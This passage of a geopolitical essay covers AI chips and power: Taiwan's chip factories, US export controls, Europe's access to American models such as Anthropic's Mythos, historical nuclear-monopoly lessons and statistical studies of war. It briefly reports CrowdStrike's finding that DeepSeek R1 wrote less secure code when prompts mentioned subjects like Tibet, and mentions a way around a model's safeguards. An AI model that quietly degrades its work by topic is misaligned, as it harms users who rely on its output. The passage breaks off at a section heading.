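China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Analysts disagree about whether TSMC's factories make the use of force more or less likely.

Some people call Taiwan's chip factories a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000, because they think the factories protect the island. China spent about $385 billion on imported chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil, and many of them came from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output. In its estimate, China's economy would shrink by nearly 17% in the first year and America's by nearly 7%. The factories also give the United States and Japan a reason to help defend Taiwan.

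An invader could not expect to seize Taiwan's chip factories in working order, because they need constant supplies of parts, chemicals and software from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable. Some American strategists have proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself, so that China could be sure of gaining nothing.

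The opposing view is that China only needs to stop Taiwan's chip factories from supplying the United States, even if it cannot use them itself. TSMC earned about 20% of its revenue from China in 2019 but 11% in 2024, while North America's share rose from about 60% to 70%. American controls have reduced what China would lose from a halt in production, and the AI boom has increased what the United States would lose. Since nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan, a blockade would slow American AI more than Chinese AI.

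The American political scientist Dale Copeland has a theory that can accommodate both views. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that dependence on trade encourages peace while a state expects the trade to continue, and war when it expects to lose access. His best-known example is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American embargo cut off most of its oil. On this theory, each new chip control weakens China's incentive to keep the peace, and each licensed sale restores a little of it.

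However, the comparison with Japan is weaker than it looks. Japan's navy would have run out of fuel without the oil fields it could capture in the Dutch East Indies, whereas China can't capture a working TSMC, and its economy and armed forces can manage without the newest AI chips.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 twenty-four times. In most games Taiwan survived with American and Japanese help, but both sides lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In 2025 CSIS published the results of 26 games about a blockade. Taiwan's natural gas, which produces more than 40% of its electricity, often ran out after about ten days. Chip factories need steady power, so China might be able to stop production without firing at them. The players began with Beijing's order already given, so the games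 don't show whether China's leaders would start a conflict or how much chips would weigh in that decision.

The timing of Chinese military pressure on Taiwan suggests that the island's chip factories have little influence on it. China held large exercises around Taiwan after an American politician's visit in August 2022, after the inauguration of Taiwan's president in May 2024 and after his speeches in October 2024 and March 2025. It held none in direct response to the American chip controls of October 2022 or October 2023. There were also crises over the island in the 1950s and in 1995–96, long before the AI race. The factories are probably still a mild deterrent, mainly because a war would ruin so much else along with them. The argument that they invite an attack becomes stronger if Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI made with Taiwanese chips will leave China permanently behind.

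### What the controls did to Chinese computing power

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Nvidia used to earn roughly a fifth to a quarter of its data centre revenue in China, which suggests that without the American chip controls China's share would be perhaps twice as large. This estimate is rough because Chinese companies also spend less. Alibaba's February 2025 plan was to spend about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in a single year. Even with free trade in chips, the United States would have a large lead.

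Even so, the shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. Scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to save compute, but this is weak evidence that the controls backfired, because companies with plenty of chips gain even more from efficient methods.

The controls have had a clearer effect on whom Chinese companies buy from. China's government had wanted a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, but the country's technology companies preferred Nvidia. After 2022 they could no longer rely on an American supplier, and in 2024 the state added a fund of about $47 billion to its existing support for the industry. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, citing security. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that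 October that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip therefore depend on Beijing's approval as well as Washington's.

China has struggled to make advanced chips at home. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC surprised Washington in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, but without ASML's most advanced machines it has to print some layers several times, which is slow and wastes chips. Huawei also relied on TSMC for its AI chips. CSIS estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of their main components to fill orders placed by a front company. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, so it is still far from independent in chipmaking.

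The United States is trying to escape its own dependence in the same way. In July 2025 the Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. If both efforts succeed, each country will have less power to coerce the other, but each will also lose less by breaking off trade, and China would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

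## Europe's dependence on American chips and models

When the United States cut off China's supply of chips, China could withhold rare earths in return. The EU also relies on American chips, as well as American AI models. Because the EU is a US ally, its experience better shows whether concentrating supply in one country causes tension without an existing rivalry. The United States announced limits on chips in January 2025 and on models in June 2026.

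### A chip rule that divided the EU

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, a week before Joe Biden left office. It set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit, while China and other adversaries remained barred. Most other countries each faced a cap of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though small orders did not count towards the cap and approved companies could exceed it.

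TRT World's *EU criticises US restrictions on AI chip exports* (2025) lists ten EU members among the unrestricted allies. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the other 17 members.

| Access to chips | EU members |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| Capped | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal, Luxembourg |

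BIS probably divided the countries this way because it worried that chips would leak to China through smaller markets. Loyalty to the United States does not explain the division, since the capped group included the three Baltic states and Poland, which spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member.

The Commission's technology chief and its trade commissioner objected the same day in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and argued that unlimited sales were in America's interest. The Baltic foreign ministers warned of "artificial divisions" in the EU's single market, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*.

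The cap was high by the standards of early 2025. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, predicted no noticeable effect on Poland in the short term, but possible harm later to its ability to develop advanced models. That harm became more plausible in February, when the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, twice a capped country's allowance.

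The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. One reason BIS gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The protests seem to have helped, but Nvidia had also fought the rule because it would have limited sales. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026 and singled out five countries in Asia and Latin America for new licences.

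### Five months to get Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could outperform most people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Because it feared misuse, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first group included Apple, Microsoft, Google and just one bank. European officials wanted their own institutions to find the flaws first, because attackers might soon have similar tools.

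Central bankers were the first to complain. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, asked that "all relevant institutions" get access to Anthropic's Mythos to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). His colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, said in an interview that he wanted the Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic "or rather the United States" (The Star, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). Theurer evidently believed that Washington would have a say in the company's decision.

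Bankers were calmer. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank and of Germany's main banking association, said the model was no reason for panic. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank confirmed that euro-area banks had no access to it but told them this was "no excuse for inertia", according to Start Magazine.

Unnamed sources told Reuters in April that Anthropic would soon give European banks access, but it is unclear from public information whether any euro-area bank has received it. Much more is known about ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

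In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. The Commission then pointed to its powers under the AI Act to enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman said it would use those powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May, and within days the company offered ENISA access. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

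On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it thought the problem too minor to justify a recall.

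The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", repeating almost word for word what she had said in January 2025. She also said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained it in late June. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, had never lost the preview version. Constantin (2026) writes in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA was cut off, but an ENISA official had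 confirmed earlier that month that the agency did not yet have active access. The US government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after the announcement. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

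The comparison with OpenAI suggests that much of the delay came from Anthropic's caution and from arguments over terms. The American order was in force for only 18 days of those five months. Washington's influence may have lasted longer, though, because Mythos remained limited to approved American users after the order ended.

The Commission has not said whether its legal powers made a difference. They probably gave it some leverage, because Anthropic sells Fable in Europe and Fable is built on the same model. If so, the AI Act gave the EU leverage that it did not have in the dispute over chips.

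### What Europe is buying and building

| Programme | Money | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund for four or five sites | None is operating |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | No fixed sum | Still a proposal |
| Commission's sovereign-cloud contracts | Up to €180 million over six years | Awarded to four European-led groups in April 2026 |
| Mistral | €1.3 billion from ASML in 2025, mostly private money overall | Selling models and building data centres |

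Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and by June companies and public bodies had proposed 60 sites in 16 countries. Five sites with 100,000 chips each would have 500,000 in total, equal to about 3% of the AI Index's world total for the end of 2025 if each chip counts as one H100, or perhaps 9% with newer chips. The rest of the world will have added many more chips by the time the sites open.

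The gigafactories would give Europe control over who uses its computers, but most of the chips would probably still come from Nvidia. The gigafactories would therefore protect Europe better against a sudden cutoff than against a long one. An American government could not easily switch off a data centre in Spain the way it switched off Fable, but it could refuse to license the next shipment of chips.

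Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of the European cloud market. The proposed cloud and AI law is meant to reduce this dependence. The Commission's own cloud contracts are worth at most €30 million a year, too little to change that share much. They may matter more as an example, because the Commission scored bidders on how well they could resist foreign laws and supply cutoffs, and other public buyers can copy the scoring. Even these contracts don't bring full independence, since one of the four winning groups uses Google technology through a venture with the French company Thales.

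Mistral is Europe's best hope for a frontier model. ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025, and the French armed forces have agreed to use its models. BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral while preparing for AI-powered cyberattacks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. But ASML's investment valued Mistral at only €11.7 billion. Eight months later, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 70 times as much. Mistral buys its chips from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder. Mistral is useful to governments that want a model the US government can't withdraw, but it is unlikely to match the best American models on its budget.

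AI is only one reason for these programmes. Europeans have worried about American cloud companies since Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, which gave them a new reason to distrust American suppliers of every kind. The June order made sovereignty easier to argue for, but the gigafactories, the cloud contracts and ASML's investment all came before it.

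### Chinese models as insurance

Eight weeks after the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, Europeans could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that had matched Mythos 5 in British government tests. Criminals could also download it, which made Europe's defensive work more urgent.

No government can recall weights that someone has already downloaded. If the United States withdrew all its models, a European company could switch to a Chinese model a few months behind, if it had enough chips. This limits how much the United States could gain by threatening to withhold models, though less so for the newest hacking tools, where a few months matter most.

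Chinese models are less attractive as a long-term replacement. The largest ones need servers full of advanced chips, which in Europe are mostly American. A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't send data to China, but it can't easily check what the training put into the model. The American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. Moonshot could also stop publishing weights, or Beijing could tell it to. After the Nexperia dispute, few European carmakers would consider China a dependable supplier.

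Europe is therefore better off keeping Chinese models as a backup than building on them. Mistral's open-weight models offer the same protection against losing access and carry less political risk, but they perform less well.

### Does dependence on an ally make conflict less likely?

The political scientist David Lake argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that weaker states often accept a stronger one's authority in return for protection and order. They give up some freedom of action, but spend less on defence and trade more. By this reasoning, Europe would do well to buy American models, save the cost of a frontier programme and use its influence as a customer and ally to get good terms. NATO's place in Project Glasswing is an example of the benefits. A European frontier programme would also add a team to the race, which usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues'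 model.

The two disputes mostly support this view. BIS withdrew the diffusion rule after four months, and the June order lasted less than three weeks. European officials protested, negotiated and looked for other suppliers, but the EU did not use its 2023 anti-coercion law and the Dutch government did not hold back ASML's machines. China reacted far more sharply to the chip controls imposed on it, so rivalry seems to matter more than dependence.

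But an ally can still use Europe's dependence to threaten it. On 21 August 2025, the EU said in a joint statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Four days later, Trump threatened measures over digital taxes and rules, including limits on chip exports. The threat plainly covered the EU, despite its planned purchases.

On the four levels of tension, this dependence has produced little more than a threat. The diffusion rule would have done economic damage if BIS had enforced it. The June order did some, since Europeans lost a model they were paying for. But the order is better described as carelessness towards allies than as coercion, because Washington demanded nothing from Europe in return for lifting it and American customers lost the model too. There was no sabotage or use of force, and the most serious transatlantic crisis of the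 period, over Greenland, had nothing to do with AI.

A Cold War dispute suggests how far such quarrels can go. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies in honouring the contracts, and Washington punished some of the companies by cutting off American supplies. The sanctions were economic coercion between allies, but Reagan lifted them in November and NATO survived. The European companies could defy Washington because they already had the designs and much of the equipment they needed. A European AI company that rents an American model over the internet could not do the same, which is the best argument for keeping some models and chips on European soil even if the alliance holds.

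## The American nuclear monopoly and the statistics of power and war

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It is the clearest modern case of one great power having a major new weapon that its main rival lacked. The Soviet Union rushed to build its own bomb and a crisis broke out over Berlin, but the great powers did not go to war with each other. One case can't show whether concentrated power makes war more likely, so political scientists have also looked for patterns in two centuries of wars. They have found several patterns, some of which contradict each other.

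### A monopoly of a few bombs

The American advantage was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. *Tempting Fate* (Avey, 2019) puts the US stockpile at 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30–35 bombers could carry atomic bombs, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack, no crew hit its target.

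The Soviet army had an estimated 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Military power as a whole was fairly evenly divided, even though only the United States had atomic weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

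In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to end the monopoly. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production. Baruch's advisers preferred ownership to inspection alone because the same plants can produce material for power stations or bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who study the plan with AI in mind in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many proposals for international control started from this dual use.

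The United States offered to reduce its arsenal in stages, each after the matching stage of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiations, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch also wanted to prevent Security Council vetoes from blocking the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the United States refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls because American troops were going home and Soviet troops still threatened Europe.

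Both positions were reasonable. The American timetable would have made the Soviet Union let in inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviets would not. But if the United States had accepted the Soviet timetable, it would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army in return for a promise.

A better timetable may not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash nuclear programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. However, a French adviser at the talks recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that in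 1947 the Soviet Union proposed something very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Soviet programme is good evidence that a rival's lead can speed up development. Stalin had given it few resources during the war with Germany. After Hiroshima he told his scientists to "build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from us". The Soviet Union, though ruined by the war, tested one four years later, with help from spies who had supplied the American design. As the model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict, the country that was behind skimped on precautions. From 1949 the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers used for drinking water. But the United States was not careful either, despite its lead, and its plant at Hanford also polluted a river and the air.

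### American talk of preventive war

A preventive war is an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. American officials knew that their nuclear monopoly would end. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread in postwar planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country should never attack first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote more directly in early 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the nuclear plants of any country that wasn't a firm ally before that country could build a bomb.

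Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1989) covers the debate over preventive war from 1949 to 1954, as the American advantage shrank and then recovered. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had said he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to. President Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memo whether the country might have a duty to start a war at the best moment. His government formally ruled out preventive war the next year.

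Trachtenberg argues that officials cared a great deal about which way the balance was moving. They were cautious in 1950 and 1951, when they felt exposed, and became bolder after rearmament restored their advantage. This counts against the view that equality is calming. *America's Cold Warrior* reports that Paul Nitze, who led the drafting of the government's new strategy in early 1950, thought war "considerably" more likely than he had the previous autumn, partly because of the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China.

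The United States may have refrained from attacking the Soviet Union partly because it could not have won quickly. It had few bombs and poor information about targets, and the Soviet army could have taken Western Europe in response. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a leading country would act if it believed it could disarm its rival in one strike.

### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water links between western Germany and West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. He thought such a state would be so dangerous to Soviet security that he was willing to confront the only nuclear power.

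Stalin was careful in how he ran the blockade. The Soviets let West Berliners buy food and coal from the Soviet zone, and Soviet officials kept working with Western ones to manage the air routes. They did not jam the radars that the Western airlift relied on, though they could have. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 instead of escalating. Avey thinks fear of American bombs contributed to this restraint, though he admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. The United States tried only once to send a nuclear signal, by moving B-29 bombers to Britain. Those bombers could not carry nuclear weapons, and the Soviets, who probably knew this, hardly reacted.

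The historian David Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union both "more restrained in its use of force" and less willing to compromise, because it feared seeming weak. That would explain why the period had so many quarrels but no great-power war. On the scale of tension used here, the superpowers reached the level of economic coercion, backed by troops who did not fire.

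The absence of a great-power war during the four years of American monopoly is, by itself, weak evidence about the monopoly's effect. If the chance of such a war were 5% a year, four years would pass without one 81% of the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had also just finished the deadliest war in history. The next large war, in Korea, began ten months after the first Soviet test. Stalin may have been more willing to approve the North Korean attack because he had the bomb, but the Communist victory in China and doubts about whether Washington would defend South Korea also encouraged him.

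### Attacks on other countries' nuclear programmes

States have attacked nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear plants in 1991. Most of the attacks happened during wars that had started for other reasons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes up to then, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

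Governments have also seriously considered many attacks they never carried out. The United States thought about striking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute.

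In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) built a data set of every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when they had already been in a violent conflict with the target, when the target was highly autocratic, or when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation seemed to make no difference.

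The estimate for earlier conflict is large but imprecise. Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and another team got the same result from their data. In a standard logit model, a coefficient of that size multiplies the odds by about 17, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to more than 120 because the outcome is so rare.

In 2012 the same scholars thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. This is stronger evidence against their forecast than against their theory, because Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024.

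Bombing is the most visible of several ways to attack a nuclear programme. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig counts preventive attacks on such programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that assassination was the most common kind, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. The number of attacks has tended to rise.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's sample covers only targets without nuclear weapons, which is its main limitation for the question of concentration. It can show when a state tries to stop another from catching up, but not whether a state that is behind will attack the leader. Few historical cases come close to such an attack. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991 and missed. The American chip controls fit the more common pattern, in which the stronger state acts to keep a rival behind.

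### Reducing the balance of power to one number

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey made the best-known early attempt to test concentration statistically in 1972. They measured the great powers every five years from 1820 to 1965 and calculated each one's share of six things: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. They averaged the six shares for each country and turned the results into an index from 0, when all the powers are equal, to 1, when one has everything:

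concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/*N*) ÷ (1 − 1/*N*)]

Here *N* is the number of great powers. If one of five powers has 60% and the others have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.40. The index is then √(0.20 ÷ 0.80), or 0.5.

Singer and his colleagues compared this index with the number of months that great powers spent at war. Higher concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. The first result fits balance-of-power theory, which holds that equality deters aggression, while the second supports the opposite theory that a dominant state keeps the peace. Splitting the period left only about 15 observations in each half, and the two world wars dominate the later one. The reversal could therefore be real or the chance result of a handful of wars.

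Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, offers a way to reconcile the two theories. He finds that wars are most frequent when capabilities are moderately concentrated and less frequent when concentration is low or high. One plausible reason is that a would-be aggressor among equals has to fear that the others will combine against it, while a dominant state faces rivals too weak to challenge it. When concentration is moderate, more than one side may think it can win.

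Mansfield also separates the number of great powers from the inequality among them, which the index combines. Two powers with shares of 75% and 25% score 0.5, the same as the group of five above, although the second-strongest state is in a very different position. He finds that the effect of each component depends on the level of the other, so a single score can hide important differences.

Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* uses data from 1816 to 1965 to distinguish two kinds of bipolarity. Wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely when alliances divided the great powers into two blocs. Studies that use "bipolar" for both situations can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

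The choice of measure would matter just as much for AI. If only the United States and China count, their shares of world AI compute since 2022 (72% and 10%) give an index of 0.76, while their notable models in 2025 (50 and 30) give 0.25. These values could fall on opposite sides of the peak in Mansfield's curve, with 0.76 on the safer side, or both could fall on the same side. Nobody has estimated such a curve for AI, and Mansfield's is based on historical measures such as armies and steel.

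Powell (1996) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that any index of power alone can predict war. In his bargaining model, war is least likely when the existing division of benefits matches what each side could expect to gain by fighting. A weak state that holds little can live peacefully beside a strong one, and so can two equals that share a disputed territory equally. War becomes more likely when a state's power no longer matches its share of the benefits. On this account, a sudden American breakthrough would be more dangerous than a large lead that other states had got used to.

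### Pairs of states and the moment of overtaking

Later scholars compared pairs of states instead of the whole system, which gave them far more observations. In "Dangerous Dyads" (1992), Stuart Bremer used more than 200,000 observations, each a pair of states in a single year between 1816 and 1965. War was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, but this mattered less than whether the two were neighbours, allies, democracies or economically advanced. Great-power pairs make up a tiny part of the sample, so the result mostly reflects other pairs.

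In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler measured the power of the strongest states by national income and asked whether a challenger was overtaking the leader. Five of the ten cases in which the two were about equal and one was passing the other led to a major war. None of the ten other cases did. This suggests that the danger is greatest when concentrated power is becoming more equal, though ten cases of overtaking are few and the five wars were not independent of each other.

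Whether one state has overtaken another depends on how power is measured. The six indicators used by Singer and his colleagues became a standard index of national power, and that index puts the Soviet Union ahead of the United States from 1971 to 1988. Avey points out that the Soviet Union was falling hopelessly behind in those years. The index gives too much weight to things like steel and too little to quality. A researcher using it would record a peaceful overtaking in 1971, while one using national income would record none.

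Avey's own count is the most relevant to a technological monopoly. Avey counts 16 wars from 1945 to 2010 between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, and 19 between states without any. There are roughly ten times as many pairs of non-nuclear states, so wars were much more frequent per pair when only one side had nuclear weapons. The monopoly may not have caused this, because nuclear powers such as the United States also have worldwide interests and large conventional forces, and would have fought more wars than most countries anyway.

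The wars on Avey's list were usually lopsided in other ways too. The median gap in income per person was three to five times as large as in wars between two non-nuclear states. He argues that a weak country can risk war with a nuclear-armed one because it poses too little danger to make a nuclear strike worthwhile, while a strong country has to be much more careful. The pattern disappears on the standard index of national power unless one leaves out Israel, which fought coalitions of much more populous neighbours. If Avey is right, a strong state facing a rival's monopoly behaves like the Soviet Union in 1948, pushing hard but stopping before war. China today is also a strong state, but unlike the Soviet Union then, it has nuclear weapons.

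### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979, Michael Wallace found a strong link between arms races and war. He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether both sides had been rapidly increasing their military spending beforehand. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 but defined an arms race differently, as growth in military spending of at least 8% a year on both sides for three years. He also dropped Wallace's practice of counting each pair of enemies in a large war as a separate war.

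| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, became wars | Other disputes | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Diehl's second change was clearly an improvement, because it counted the First World War as one event rather than as several confirmations of a theory. After both changes, most wars had no arms race before them, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

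Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement in 1997 by comparing the two methods and extending the data to 1993. She found that disputes were more likely to become wars after both sides had built up their forces, but only in the period before nuclear weapons. The exception matters most for the United States and China, since both are nuclear powers.

All three studies began with disputes, so they would have missed any arms race that prevented a dispute from starting. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead began with pairs of rivals and looked for arms races among them, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals. This is the best of the four designs, but it can't rule out that rivals arm because they already expect to fight.

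AI companies in both the United States and China have increased their spending by far more than 8% a year, so AI would count as an arms race if Diehl's rule applied to their investment. But most of that money pays for commercial products. The studies measured governments' military spending, which is much better evidence that two states were preparing to fight each other.

### From steel and warheads to AI models

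A rival's AI is harder for a government to detect than the Soviet bomb was for the United States. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The United States learned of the test because an aircraft picked up radioactive particles. Training an AI model produces no fallout to detect, and a laboratory can keep a finished model secret. Governments will therefore act on guesses about who is ahead, and the historical indexes offer little evidence about what happens when those guesses are wrong.

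The data also don't cover changes as fast as those in AI. The nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but the American lead in AI is a matter of months, so that lead could open and close between two of Singer's five-year measurements. A short lead gives the leader less time to exploit it and its rivals less reason to fear it, unless the leader's AI starts to improve itself fast enough to make the lead grow.

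Private ownership limits a government's control over AI but does not remove it. Truman could offer to give up American bombs because the government owned them, while a president today would have to bargain with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI or force them. But private companies also made most of the steel in Singer's index, and he counted it as national power because governments could take it over in wartime. The June 2026 order that switched off Anthropic's models worldwide showed that Washington can already control a frontier model, at least for a few weeks.

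The finding that rivalry matters probably applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on how AI is measured. Earlier violence strongly predicted attacks on nuclear programmes, and alliances mattered more than the balance of power in Bremer's pairs of states. The difference between how China and Europe responded to American chip controls fits this pattern. The United States and China have fought one war, in Korea, and remain in dispute over Taiwan.

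## Would a rival attack a state close to superintelligence?

Superintelligence would be AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, but some strategists think a country close to building it first would be in danger of attack. The attack might be an all-out preventive war, or a much smaller operation against data centres, power stations or researchers. The argument for expecting one has four premises:

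1. Superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over other states.
2. A rival would see it coming.
3. The rival could stop it.
4. The rival would not believe any promise to share the benefits.

The argument depends on all four. For example, a government has little reason to risk war over a modest advantage, or to bomb a data centre if the work will move to another.

### Would superintelligence decide a war?

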